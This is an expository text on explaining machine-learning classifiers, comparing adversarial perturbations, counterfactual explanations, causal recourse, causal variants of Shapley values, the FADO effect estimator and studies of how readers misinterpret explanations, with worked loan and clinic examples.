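An explanation for a person usually needs a limit on how many inputs change, because people can follow only a few changes. An attacker who wants to escape notice often prefers a limit on how much any single input changes. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and each weight is either 0.001 or -0.001. Changing one number from 0 to 1 moves the score by only 0.001, but changing every number by 0.01, with each change pushing the score the same way, moves it by about 1.5. Nobody would see the difference in the image, and a map of the changes would not show where the object is.

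Adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations also differ in purpose. An attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels an image that still looks the same, whereas the new class in a counterfactual explanation may be correct for the altered instance. An attack is useful for testing robustness, even if it alters every pixel, because it reveals a real weakness in the classifier. But it explains little about why the network classified the original image as a bird, although the change did cause the new output.

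Elliott and colleagues wanted to know why these perturbations don't settle on the object. They suspected that a deep network can magnify a tiny change from one layer to the next, so that the search finds changes that exploit this instead of changes to the bird. They therefore added a penalty for disturbing the network's intermediate layers. The search minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ_l ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²,

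where M is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, T is a negative target, and C_l is the list of activations in layer l. The resulting changes were still invisible, but they concentrated on the object. The researchers made a map by measuring how much each pixel had changed and blurring the result.

In a test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, a box drawn around the highlighted area missed the object in 43% of cases with the penalty, compared with 46% without it and 44% for the best existing methods. A variant that also used gradients missed it in 41%. In a second test, where a method must pick one point on the object, the penalty raised the success rate from 81.2% to 85.1%, but the best existing method reached 88.0%. The researchers chose which layers to penalise partly by trying them on the first 1,000 photographs of the first test, so the small advantage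 in that test may not be reliable.

Both tests also assume that the network uses the object. If it recognised birds by the sky behind them, an accurate map would highlight the sky and fail both tests. The penalty has a similar drawback because it excludes changes that exploit the network's instability. That instability is part of how the network behaves, so an explanation that omits it makes the network look more reliable than it is.

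Elliott and colleagues thought the technology of the time could not restrict the search to plausible photographs, because no generator could produce them even at 224 by 224 pixels. Image generators have since improved enough to make such a search practical. But its results also depend on the generator, so a change to the bird may reflect what the generator can easily produce as well as what the classifier responds to.

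*FIMAP* uses the smallest perturbation to measure feature importance. Its software trains one network to imitate the classifier and another to generate a perturbation for any instance, so each explanation takes a single pass. When the boundary between the classes is roughly straight, the perturbation points in the same direction as LIME's weights or in the opposite direction. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues infer that features which contribute little to the perturbation contributed little to the classification. Dan is a counterexample, because his smallest change involves only his job. The second network is also trained to change the imitation's output, so its perturbation may not change the real classifier's. An analyst should run the real classifier on the altered instance to check that its class changes.

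### Two senses of "counterfactual"

Work on counterfactual explanations uses "counterfactual" to mean an altered input, whereas Pearl uses it to mean a claim about a past case with its background conditions unchanged. Elliott and colleagues trace the altered-input sense to the philosopher David Lewis, who evaluated counterfactual claims by considering the most similar possible worlds. They explain that image researchers usually follow Lewis because nobody has a full causal model of an image.

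Liu and Lorini define "if A were true, B would be true" as holding for an instance if B is true in all the instances closest to it where A is true. Distance is the number of features that differ. For example, "if Alice were male or an owner, f would accept her" is true because the closest such instances differ from hers only in gender or only in ownership, and f accepts both.

Pearl's method has three steps, which Chen and colleagues also use as the basis for FANS:

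1. Abduction uses what happened to work out the background conditions of the case.
2. Action sets a variable to a new value.
3. Prediction calculates the outcome from the new value and the same background conditions.

For Alice's lender, the first step adds nothing because nothing about the case is hidden. The second step changes an entry and the third runs f. So if someone finds an altered form that f accepts, it is also true in Pearl's sense that f would have accepted Alice with those entries. The two senses coincide when the classifier is deterministic, all its inputs are on record, and the claim is about how specified entries affect the output. The search also uses a measure of distance, which Pearl's definition does not require. This measure determines which of the many true counterfactuals the applicant hears about.

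The agreement no longer holds if the classifier uses chance. Suppose another lender gives Alice 5 points, adds a random number between 0 and 10, and accepts totals of at least 10. Alice is rejected, so her random number must have been below 5. Owning property is worth 2 more points. If an analyst changes that entry and runs the program again, it draws a new random number, and the altered form has a 70% chance of being accepted. But to find out what would have happened to Alice's own application, the analyst has to keep her original number. The extra points would have been enough only if that number was at least 3, and the chance of that, given that it was below 5, is 40%. If the lender had recorded the number, the analyst could tell for certain whether she would have been accepted.

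The two senses can also disagree about a deterministic classifier when the "if" clause is about the output. By Liu and Lorini's definition, "if f had accepted Alice, she would have been male or an owner" is true, because the closest accepted instances are the same two as before. In Pearl's sense it is false, because setting the output to "accept" changes nothing on her form.

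## When real-world attributes affect one another

A change in someone's life can alter several entries on a form at once, even though each entry can be edited separately. For example, a lender might add an applicant's income and savings, both in thousands of pounds, and accept totals of at least 83. Emma earns 50 and has savings of 20, so her total is 70 and the lender rejects her. In this example, each extra unit of income also raises a person's savings by 0.3, because people who earn more can save more.

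| Change | Income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Income entry raised by 10 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Emma's income rises by 10 | 60 | 23 | 83 |
| Emma's savings rise by 10 | 50 | 30 | 80 |

Editing the income entry adds 10 to the score, which isn't enough for Emma to get the loan. A real pay rise of the same size adds 13 once her savings have grown as a result, and she gets the loan. Savings don't affect income in this example, so editing the savings entry changes the score by as much as a real change in savings would. An extra unit of real income therefore helps an applicant more than an extra unit of savings, even though the lender gives both entries the same weight.

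The 0.3 has to be a causal effect. If people from wealthy families tend to earn more and have more savings, the records could show the same pattern even if income had no effect on savings. Emma's pay rise would then add only 10.

### Recourse as an intervention on the person

Recourse is advice on how to get a different decision. Recourse based on a counterfactual explanation that changes only Emma's income would require her to earn 13 more, when 10 more would be enough. The error can also go the other way, as it did for Alice, who would have had to give up her job to buy a flat.

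Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argued in a 2021 paper that recourse should be a causal intervention rather than a search for the nearest record that the classifier accepts. For example, if a rejected applicant is told to get a higher degree, getting it will also affect their age and later salary, so a search that changes only the education entry produces a record that will never match the applicant.

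Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals show how to calculate the consequences of such an action. For Emma, savings = 0.3 × income + U, where U is everything else that affects her savings. Her record implies that U = 20 − 15 = 5. Setting her income to 60 and keeping her U gives savings of 18 + 5 = 23. An adviser can repeat this for other actions and recommend the easiest one that gets her the loan. If she acts only on her income, she needs to raise it by 13/1.3 = 10.

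The adviser needs the classifier and an equation for every input that the action affects, but doesn't need to know what determines Emma's income, because the action sets it. If her U is unknown, for example because the equation for savings contains a quantity missing from her record, the adviser can give only a probability of success.

Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, keep the search for a nearby record but change the measure of distance. For a feature without known causes, the distance is the usual one between its old and new values. For a feature v with known causes, they use

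d_v = distance( x′_v , g_v(x′_parents) ),

where x′ is the altered record and g_v gives the average value of v for people whose parents, the direct causes of v, have the values in x′. An altered record is therefore close if its values fit together causally, even when some of them differ greatly from the original ones.

This measure leaves out what is particular to the person. Suppose U averages 0 over all applicants. Emma has 5 more in savings than is typical for her income, so the measured distance from her unchanged record to itself is 5. If her income rises to 60, the ideal value for her savings is 18, less than she has now. The three-step calculation gives 23 because it keeps her U.

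Mahajan and colleagues also depart from the standard notion of an intervention, which cuts a variable off from its causes. They consider a person whose income affects their rent, and whose rent affects their savings. Setting the rent freely could make it exceed the person's income, so they let income continue to constrain it. This is sensible for advice, because no applicant could follow a recommendation to pay more rent than they earn. Mahajan and colleagues add that an analyst can treat a feature as having no causes if the person can change it independently.

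Some of their constraints are less clearly causal than they suggest. For example, they say that raising a person's level of education causes their age to increase. The constraint holds because a degree takes time, and people age during that time whether or not they study.

Mahajan and colleagues mainly argue that a recommendation can look realistic and still be infeasible. A search that stays close to the training data may recommend having a master's degree at the same age, because many people of that age have one, even though earning the degree takes time. They call a recommendation globally feasible if it gets the desired class, respects the causal model and keeps values within their possible range, which excludes an age of 300. It is locally feasible if it also suits the individual's circumstances, such as family reasons for not moving to another city.

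A full causal model is seldom available, so they offer three methods that need different amounts of causal knowledge:

- The model-based method needs equations for some features and uses ordinary distance for the rest.
- The approximate method needs only simple rules, for example that age can't fall or that one feature rises with another.
- The example-based method needs people to label proposed changes as feasible or not, and trains a generator on their answers.

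They compared these methods with CEM, which uses a network trained on the data to keep its altered records realistic. One test used three simulated features, of which the third rises with the other two. The chance of the desired outcome rises with the first two features but falls with the third, so raising the first two alone would increase that chance more than raising all three. Another test used a known causal model of grape growing, and the last used the American census records. For the census test, they chose a sample in which younger people were more likely to have high incomes, so that the data conflicted with the rule that age can't fall.

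Every method always produced a record with the desired class, but CEM often broke the causal rules. Its feasibility score was zero on the simulated features and about 40% on the other two datasets. All three causal methods did better. The zero may overstate CEM's failure, because a method that completely fails one half of a rule scores zero overall. With 100 labelled examples, the example-based method satisfied the rule about age nearly 80% of the time.

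These results support the claim that following the data does not guarantee feasibility. They are weaker evidence that the new methods give good advice, because the tests check the same rules that the researchers gave to the methods or used to label the examples, and no applicants tried to follow the recommendations.

### Direct and indirect effects in Shapley explanations

The usual Shapley explanations do not credit a feature for its effects on other features. The marginal version changes some entries without adjusting the others, and the conditional version uses correlations both from cause to effect and from effect to cause. Several later versions add a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects.

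Beth's application to the lender that requires both a job and property is enough to compare the methods. Suppose that having a job affects whether people own property, and that the two have no common cause. The graph then has arrows from job to property, from job to the output and from property to the output. As before, half of the applicants have a job. Of these, 80% own property, compared with 20% of the others. The average output is 0.4 and Beth's is 1, so each method divides the difference of 0.6 between her job and her property.

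Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Rowat and Feige introduced in 2020, allow only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so Beth's job always comes first. The average output rises from 0.4 to 0.8 when the job is known and to 1 when the property is known too, so the job scores 0.4 and the property scores 0.2.

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in the same year, set a feature's real-world attribute and let the attributes it affects change too. The symmetric version averages a feature's contributions over every order in which the features can be set. Setting Beth's job first again raises the average from 0.4 to 0.8. Setting her property first raises it only to 0.5, because giving people property does not give them jobs. Setting her job then adds 0.5. The job's Shapley value is therefore (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45, and the property's is 0.15.

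Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, set the value that passes along a single arrow instead of setting a whole feature. For example, an analyst can tell the classifier that everyone has a job while property ownership still follows people's real employment. Their method, DAG-SHAP, averages over all orders in which the arrow into a feature comes before the arrow out of it. There are three such orders here:

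| Order | Average output after each step |
|---|---|
| Job to property, job to output, property to output | 0.4, 0.8, 1 |
| Job to property, property to output, job to output | 0.4, 0.5, 1 |
| Job to output, job to property, property to output | 0.5, 0.8, 1 |

In the last order, every form first lists the applicant as having a job. Half of the applicants own property, so the average output rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Next, property ownership rises to 80%, the rate it would have if everyone had a job. Finally, the property entry becomes 1 for everyone. Averaged over the three orders, the arrow from job to property scores 0.1, the one from job to the output about 0.33, and the one from property to the output about 0.17. A feature's score is the sum of its outgoing arrows' scores, so the job feature scores about 0.43.

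An analyst can also split the job's score under the other methods into a direct part, from changing the job entry in the classifier's input, and an indirect part, from the resulting change in property ownership.

| Method | Job, direct | Job, indirect | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Asymmetric | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Causal, symmetric | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Edge intervention | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

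Sun and colleagues object that asymmetric values leave out what a cause adds when its effect is already in place. For example, entering "has a job" for someone who already owns property raises the average output by 0.5, but the asymmetric method never makes this comparison, so the direct part in the second row is only 0.10. The objection matters only if the two inputs interact in the classifier. Emma's lender simply adds income and savings, so the asymmetric and edge methods give the same scores.

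They also call it incoherent to set an effect without its cause, as symmetric causal values do. That is too strong, because a relative could give a flat to someone without a job. But the complaint is reasonable if the explanation is supposed to credit Beth's job for helping her buy her flat.

Their worked example supports them less well. X₁ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, X₂ is X₁ plus a second number drawn the same way, and the output is the larger of the two. For the instance X₁ = 1, X₂ = 2, they report scores of 3/2 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂, and argue that X₁ deserves more because it influences X₂. But these scores are measured from an output of 0, while their definition starts from the average output, which is 1. With that starting point, DAG-SHAP and the asymmetric method both give each feature 1/2.

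In the reported experiments, DAG-SHAP performs much better than the alternatives. The next table gives the average error for a neural network on simulated data, census records and data about young men's wages.

| Method | Simulated | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge intervention | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal, symmetric | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
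| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

The errors are distances from a benchmark that Sun and colleagues built themselves. They split each cause into several copies, one for each of its outgoing arrows, calculated asymmetric values for the copies and added them up. Setting one copy then has the same effect as setting one arrow, so the benchmark is nearly DAG-SHAP calculated in another way. The experiments are good evidence that the software computes what it should, but not that DAG-SHAP is the right way to divide the credit.

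Asymmetric values require the least causal knowledge, only the order of causes and effects. Symmetric causal values require enough of the causal graph to predict the effect of setting each feature. DAG-SHAP requires the arrows between all the features and a way to predict each feature from its direct causes.

The asymmetric score for Beth's job is easy to state and in principle possible to check, because it equals the lender's acceptance rate if everyone had a job, minus the present rate. The other methods lack this practical advantage because they average over comparisons that correspond to no single policy. Beth cannot learn from any of the scores that the lender would reject her if she lost her job, whatever happened to her flat.

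### Effects on the true outcome

All the methods so far concern the classifier's output. Changing the true outcome is a different problem, most obviously when an input is an effect of that outcome.

Suppose a clinic's classifier diagnoses infections from patients' temperatures. A drug that only lowers the fever changes a real-world attribute and therefore the diagnosis, but the patient is still infected. Under a method for recourse, the drug would count as a success because it changes the classifier's output, so an adviser has to decide whether the aim is to change the diagnosis or to cure the infection.

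Partial dependence is a common way to summarise how a model's output varies with one feature. The analyst enters a value x for that feature on every record, leaves the other features Z as they are, and averages the outputs:

PD(x) = E[f(x, Z)].

It is the marginal expectation for a single known feature. As the statisticians Zhao and Hastie pointed out, it also has the same form as the adjustment formula that Pearl uses to calculate the effect of an intervention. If f(x, z) equals the average true outcome among people with X = x and Z = z, then PD(x) equals E[Y | do(x)] whenever Z meets the back-door condition:

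- Z contains no effects of X.
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. If the only such path runs through a common cause, including that cause in Z is enough.

In the example of Cheryl's bananas, a model that predicts migraines from bananas and potassium deficiency has the same partial dependence with a banana as without one, which is correct. If the model is trained on bananas alone, Z lacks the common cause, potassium deficiency, and the partial dependence reproduces the misleading gap between 65% and 12%.

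Including more features can also cause an error. Suppose the amount a person can repay is the sum of their income and savings, and a model predicts it perfectly from both. When income rises by 10, the model's partial dependence rises by 10. The true effect is 13, because the extra income also raises savings by 3. Savings should not be in Z because they are an effect of income. A model trained on income alone would give the right answer, provided that nothing else affects both income and savings.

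In the clinic example, no choice of features gives the partial dependence a causal interpretation. The infection raises the temperature, so the path between them is a single arrow into X, with no variable in between that Z could include to block it. A model could predict infections very well even though its partial dependence gives no information about the effect of lowering a temperature. An analyst can't tell from the data alone which of these situations applies, and so needs a causal graph, though not all the equations.

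### FADO's attempt to learn effects from a table

*FADO* proposes to estimate effects on the true outcome without asking the analyst for a graph. It does not explain a classifier at all. Its input is a table of observations with the true outcome in one column, and for each feature i it estimates

τ_i = ( E[Y | do(X_i = 1)] − E[Y | do(X_i = −1)] ) / σ_Y,

where σ_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome. The features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so τ compares setting the feature one standard deviation above its mean with setting it one below.

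The method is a neural network with 14.2 million parameters. The researchers generated tables from eleven kinds of random causal models, calculated the true effects from each model, and trained the network to predict those effects from the table. For a new table with 3 to 15 features, the network returns every effect in one pass.

Five small causal patterns show where such effects differ from SHAP scores. The figures are averages over 50 random versions of each pattern. SHAP uses a different scale, so its scores matter here only for whether they are near zero.

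| Pattern | Feature | True effect | FADO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | The cause | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Common cause | Shares an observed cause with the outcome | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Chain | The earlier cause | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Chain | The later cause | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Effect of the outcome | The effect | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Common effect | Caused by the outcome and another feature | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

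SHAP gives high scores to effects of the outcome because they help predict it, as a fever helps predict an infection. When one cause affects the outcome through a later cause, SHAP gives the earlier one a score of almost zero, because the model can use the later one instead. These scores are correct as a description of the fitted model but wrong as a guide to what to change in the world.

FADO correctly identifies which effects are zero in all five patterns, but it underestimates the nonzero effects by 30% to 50%. The paper therefore recommends using it to rank features rather than to measure effects.

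Some causal models make it possible to tell cause from effect without an experiment. If the outcome is a multiple of the feature plus independent noise, and the noise is not normally distributed, an equation of the same form generally fails in the opposite direction because the leftover noise is not independent of the outcome. If everything is linear and normally distributed, both directions fit equally well, and FADO can rely only on how common each kind of model was in its training.

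In tests on 500 new random models per setting, each with five features, FADO's estimates for linear models had a correlation with the true effects of 0.98 when the noise was not normal and 0.79 when it was. With hidden common causes, the correlation was 0.83. SHAP's correlations in these three settings were between 0.48 and 0.52. LiNGAM, which assumes linear equations and noise that is not normal, had a correlation of 1.00 where its assumptions held.

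The test models came from the same families as the training models, which favours FADO. do-Shapley, which divides effects on the true outcome and is given the true causal model, did better than FADO when there were hidden common causes (0.94 against 0.80 in the linear case).

FADO did less well on data from a marketing experiment, in which a shop randomly chose which customers received an email and recorded who visited its website. The researchers added a column that copied the outcome with some noise. Because this column is an effect of the outcome, its true effect on the outcome is 0, but FADO estimated 1.03. The email had a true effect of 0.22 according to the experiment, but FADO estimated −0.01. SHAP also ranked the copied column first. FADO distinguishes causes from effects perfectly in the small patterns but failed to do so on this real data, possibly because a near copy of the outcome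 contains too little noise to reveal the causal direction.

Another test used a light tunnel with adjustable lamps and known physical effects. FADO gave its highest score, 0.92, to an infrared sensor that has no effect on the outcome, and 0.66 to the blue lamp, whose true effect was 1.70. *FADO* states that SHAP also ranked the sensor first, but in its reported figures SHAP ranked the blue lamp first. FADO's estimate for the sensor was among its most uncertain, which would have given a careful user some warning.

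On 124 randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect correlated at 0.85 with the trials' own results, compared with 0.96 for a method designed for that task. These trials are a fairly easy test of causal reasoning, because randomisation removes common causes of treatment and outcome, so a simple comparison of the two groups is enough.

### Is a true causal model necessary and sufficient?

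Karimi claims that a true causal model is necessary and sufficient for explanation, and offers a theorem for each claim. He considers six questions, two each about the data, the model and its decisions. He defines an answer as "accurate and complete" if it is exactly what the true causal model predicts.

Sufficiency follows almost immediately from this definition, because anyone who has the true model can calculate what it predicts. The answer may still be only a probability, as it was for the lender that added an unrecorded random number to Alice's points.

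Under the necessity theorem, any model that differs from the true one, in an equation or in the distribution of its background conditions, yields a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions. The theorem assumes that any two different causal models yield different answers to at least one question. Since the correct answers are by definition those of the true model, the theorem restates this assumption.

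Karimi denies that this is a tautology. He compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, a standard that researchers can define and approach but rarely reach. The comparison is a fair defence of having an ideal, but a less accurate classifier can still be useful, and the theorem does not show that any single question requires the whole causal model.

Karimi separates the classifier from the causal model of the world, but both theorems are about a single true model, that of the "data-generating process". In the proof of sufficiency, this model's variables include the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it seems to cover both the world and the classifier.

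In the proof of necessity, however, Karimi argues that explaining how a classifier turns inputs into outputs requires causal information, because observed data give only associations, which may reflect a hidden common cause or an arrow from Y to X. These are obstacles if Y is the true outcome, such as an infection that causes a fever, but not if Y is the classifier's output. The output does not cause the input, and an analyst who can run f does not have to infer its behaviour from past cases.

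Emma's lender is a counterexample to the stronger reading of the claim. In one causal model of the world, income raises savings. In another, family wealth raises both, and income has no effect on savings. The lender's classifier is the same in both models, so an analyst who believes the wrong one can still correctly predict the effect of every edit to the entries, including how much the score rises when the income entry goes up by 10, and is wrong only about how an actual pay rise would affect Emma.

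Karimi is right that recourse and claims about the true outcome require causal knowledge of the world. He also accepts that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on its purpose, and that correlation-based scores may be enough to detect patterns or biases, which is a more defensible position than the theorem.

As a remedy, he proposes that researchers concentrate on discovering causal models. He acknowledges that even unlimited observational data often fit several graphs, and that the search becomes very hard as the number of variables grows. FADO's mistakes with the copied column and the infrared sensor suggest that, for now, it is safer to base advice on experiments and knowledge of the subject than on a graph or an effect software has inferred from a table.

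## How readers interpret explanations and how claims can be made precise

An accurate explanation of a classifier can still leave its reader with a false belief about the world. When Alice learns that the lender's program would have accepted her if she owned property, she may conclude that buying a flat would make her a safer borrower, though nobody has tested this. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) used two experiments with a total of 364 participants to test whether people draw such conclusions.

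### Tom and the office plant

Participants read about a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. The first experiment randomly assigned 93 people to three groups. The control group read nothing about AI. The prediction group learned that an AI system uses certain factors to predict whether people earn at least £30,000 a year, and that it predicts that Tom earns less. The explanation group learned the same and also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor. For example, one explanation was that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

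Some of the nine factors, such as education, plausibly affect salary. Others, such as the plant or a smart watch, seem irrelevant, and some, such as expensive clothes or a rented penthouse, are more likely to be effects of a high salary. For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with it to earn more, which is about association, and whether they would recommend that Tom act on it "with the hope of increasing his salary", which is about intervention.

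The table gives p-values, which are the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ.

| Groups compared | Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2, without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and prediction | Predictive value | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Control and prediction | Willingness to recommend | 0.74 | below 0.001 |
| Prediction and explanation | Predictive value | 0.36 | 0.31 |
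| Prediction and explanation | Willingness to recommend | below 0.001 | 0.02 |

In both experiments, the explanations made people more willing to recommend acting on a factor, but did not detectably change how well they thought it predicted salary. So people seem to have inferred "this would raise Tom's salary" from "this goes with a high salary" without thinking the association was any stronger. But the first experiment had only about 31 people per group, so its p-value of 0.36 is weak evidence that the explanations had no effect on the prediction rating.

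The figure of 0.02 comes from a table of comparisons in the preprint by Tešić and Hahn. The text of both versions gives it for the difference between the control and prediction groups, but the table gives a value below 0.001 for that difference. If the table is right, the main result was less clear-cut in the larger experiment than in the first, and merely learning that an AI system uses a factor made people more willing to recommend it.

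Tešić and Hahn found a small effect in the first experiment, with an η² of 0.03, which means that people's group accounted for about 3% of the variation in their ratings. The groups did not differ significantly in their recommendations about education and job sector, which people already considered worth acting on, but they did differ on the other seven factors taken together, where a causal reading is most likely to be wrong.

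In the second experiment, half of the 271 new participants read a note warning that a factor can be correlated with a higher salary without causing it. The explanation group's version added that AI systems learn correlations and that their explanations describe these correlations. In that group, the note lowered willingness to recommend acting (p = 0.01), to a level that did not differ significantly from the prediction group's. Tešić and Hahn do not report the size of the reduction. According to the preprint's table, people who read both the explanations and the note were still more willing to recommend acting than control participants who read a note (p = 0.002). The note seems to have removed the extra effect of the explanations, but not the effect of hearing that an AI system uses the factor.

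The note is not quite accurate, because "If Tom had owned a plant, the system would have predicted a higher salary" is a causal claim about the system's output, and running a real system once could test it. A more accurate note would tell readers that the explanation shows what would change the prediction, not what would change Tom's salary. Tešić and Hahn did not test such a note.

The design leaves several other things open:

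- Tešić and Hahn invented the AI system and its explanations. In every explanation, one change was enough by itself to alter the prediction, even when the change was buying a plant.
- A recommendation is an imperfect measure of causal belief. Some questions told participants to assume that Tom had the money and time, so anyone who saw even a slight chance of a benefit had little reason to advise against trying.
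- No group saw another type of explanation, such as a chart of SHAP scores, so the results do not show that counterfactual explanations mislead people more than other kinds.
- All the participants were lay people from the UK or Ireland judging salaries, a familiar subject. Tešić and Hahn expect an effect at least as large in unfamiliar domains, and suspect that explanations with several factors would have less effect.

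The second experiment repeated the main result of the first with new people, but with the same researchers and materials, so it is not an independent replication. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* reports four experiments in which participants read a series of AI decisions with explanations, rated how helpful the explanations were, and then predicted the system's decisions in new cases. The prediction task tests whether people understand the classifier, but someone could predict every decision correctly and still be wrong about what affects the true outcome.

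### Experts and published studies

Doctors may be harder to mislead, because they know far more about the causes of disease than most people know about the causes of high salaries, but they may also act on what they conclude. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure with the help of AI. When the AI was biased and came with explanations, the clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This is a reason not to assume that expertise protects people from bad explanations, but the study measured diagnoses, so it does not show whether the clinicians mistook the AI's features for causes of the disease.

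Published research offers another way to find out how specialists read these scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists three statements that, according to its authors, Sarpong and Commey, have all appeared in applied papers:

- a feature caused the prediction
- raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score
- one feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon.

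They call such misreadings "pervasive", but they give no count and cite none of the papers. The list therefore illustrates the mistakes without showing how common they are. Estimating their frequency in medicine would require taking a defined sample of papers that report SHAP or similar scores and counting how many treat a score as the effect of changing something about the patient.

### Claims about the classifier and claims about the world

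Afroogh and colleagues classify explanations by whether they concern the model or the world and whether the relationships they describe are causal or correlational.

| | About the model | About the world |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Type 1: correctly identifies causes inside the model | Type 3: correctly identifies causes inside the model but wrongly implies that they are causes in the world |
| Correlational | Type 2: wrongly presents correlations inside the model as causes | Type 4: presents correlations in the model as explanations of the world |

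Each of the three statements from applied papers has a counterpart for the lenders in earlier examples.

The statement "Not owning property caused Alice's rejection" belongs to type 1 if it means that changing the "owner" entry on her form would have changed the output. Running f on the altered form supports such a statement directly, although Sarpong and Commey hold that no standard attribution method supports it without strong assumptions about how the data arose. The same statement would be an error of type 2 if it rested only on a score that reflects correlations, such as the conditional Shapley score for an attribute that f ignores.

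"Emma's income has a Shapley value of 10, so one more unit of income would add 10 to her score" is also a causal claim about the classifier, but it is false. Her lender computes the score by adding income and savings. If the average income is 40 and hers is 50, income has a marginal Shapley value of 10, but raising the income entry by one unit adds only 1 to her score. The claim mistakes a comparison with the average applicant for a rate of change. Type 2 is the nearest cell in the table, but it fits poorly because the claim doesn't mistake a correlation for a cause.

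The claim "Owning property matters more than address for whether people repay, because f uses ownership and ignores address" is a type 3 error. The second half correctly describes what causes f's outputs, but it is no evidence for the first half.

The table is of limited use because three of its four cells describe errors. It has no place for "f accepts a smaller share of applicants from the centre", which can be a true and harmless statement of correlation, or for a causal claim about repayment that rests on a good experiment. The row and column headings are more useful than the cells, because a reader can use them to ask whether any claim is about the classifier or the world, and whether it describes correlation or causation.

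A feature can matter to a classifier without being correlated with the true outcome. Afroogh and colleagues point out such features, which are called suppressor variables. Suppose a clinic weighs patients in their clothes and also records the weight of the clothes. A classifier that predicts a disease from body weight would subtract the weight of the clothes from the total. Changing the entry for clothes changes the classifier's output, so a perturbation method correctly gives that entry a high score. But heavy clothes neither cause the disease nor correlate with it, so a doctor would be wrong to infer either from the score.

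Whether an explanation describes a model accurately is a separate question from whether the model relies on the right evidence, but even people who insist on this distinction can easily lose track of it. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study of software that assigns brain-scan protocols based on doctors' written requests. Removing the words that Integrated Gradients highlighted made the software much less accurate. Experts found that the highlighted words were often generic and that the method had missed clinically decisive concepts. Afroogh and colleagues infer that the highlighting often misrepresented how the model reasons. But since removing the words reduced accuracy, the highlighting may have been right about the software, and the experts' complaint may really be that the software relies on the wrong words.

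The philosopher David Watson makes a similar distinction in *Conceptual Challenges for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022). He argues that people ask for explanations to be faithful without settling what they should be faithful to. An explanation can be faithful to the model or to the system in the world that the model is supposed to represent. An accurate explanation of a bad model is faithful only to the model. For the software that reads scan requests, removing words tests whether an explanation is faithful to the model, while the experts' review tests something closer to whether it is faithful to the world.

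Watson also objects that most explanation methods neglect error rates and severe testing. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defines a severe test of a claim as one that the claim would probably have failed if it were false. Flipping the employment entry on Alice's form, which leaves her rejected, is a poor test of the claim that f ignores employment. The same flip changes the output for 12 of the 16 possible forms, and hers is one of the other four. If an auditor drew five forms at random, with all 16 equally likely each time, the chance that the flip would change none of their outputs would be about one in a thousand.

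The severity of a test depends on which alternative it is meant to rule out. Suppose an auditor changes the address on 20 randomly chosen forms and the classifier's decision never changes. If address affected the decision on 10% of forms, the auditor had an 88% chance of seeing at least one change. If it affected 1%, the chance was only 18%, and the auditor would need about 300 forms to raise it to 95%. A finding of no effect therefore means little without the number of forms and how the auditor chose them.

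### A count of claims that exceed their evidence

Joshi and colleagues made the kind of count that Sarpong and Commey's list lacks, though for a different literature. They collected 186 claims about the internal workings of language models from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They chose the papers to cover the main types of method, without a formal sampling scheme.

Each claim received two grades, one for what its method can establish and one for its wording. Both grades used Pearl's levels of association (level 1), intervention (level 2) and counterfactuals (level 3). Among methods, for example, training a probe to read a property from a network's activations is at level 1, and switching off part of the network is at level 2. Among wordings, "is decodable from" is at level 1, "mediates" is at level 2, and "encodes" and "the circuit" are at level 3. A claim has a gap if its wording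 is at a higher level than its method. If researchers conclude from a probe that a network "encodes" a property, the gap is two levels.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, extracted and graded the claims. People defined the levels, reviewed worked examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then graded all the claims independently.

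Of the 185 claims that could have a gap, 53.5% had one (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). The gap was one level for 41.1% of claims and two levels for 12.4%. Gaps were about as common in the body of a paper as in its abstract, so lack of space does not explain them. When the researchers treated 12 claims as having no gap because the gap depended only on a conventional verb or the word "the", the share fell to 47.0%.

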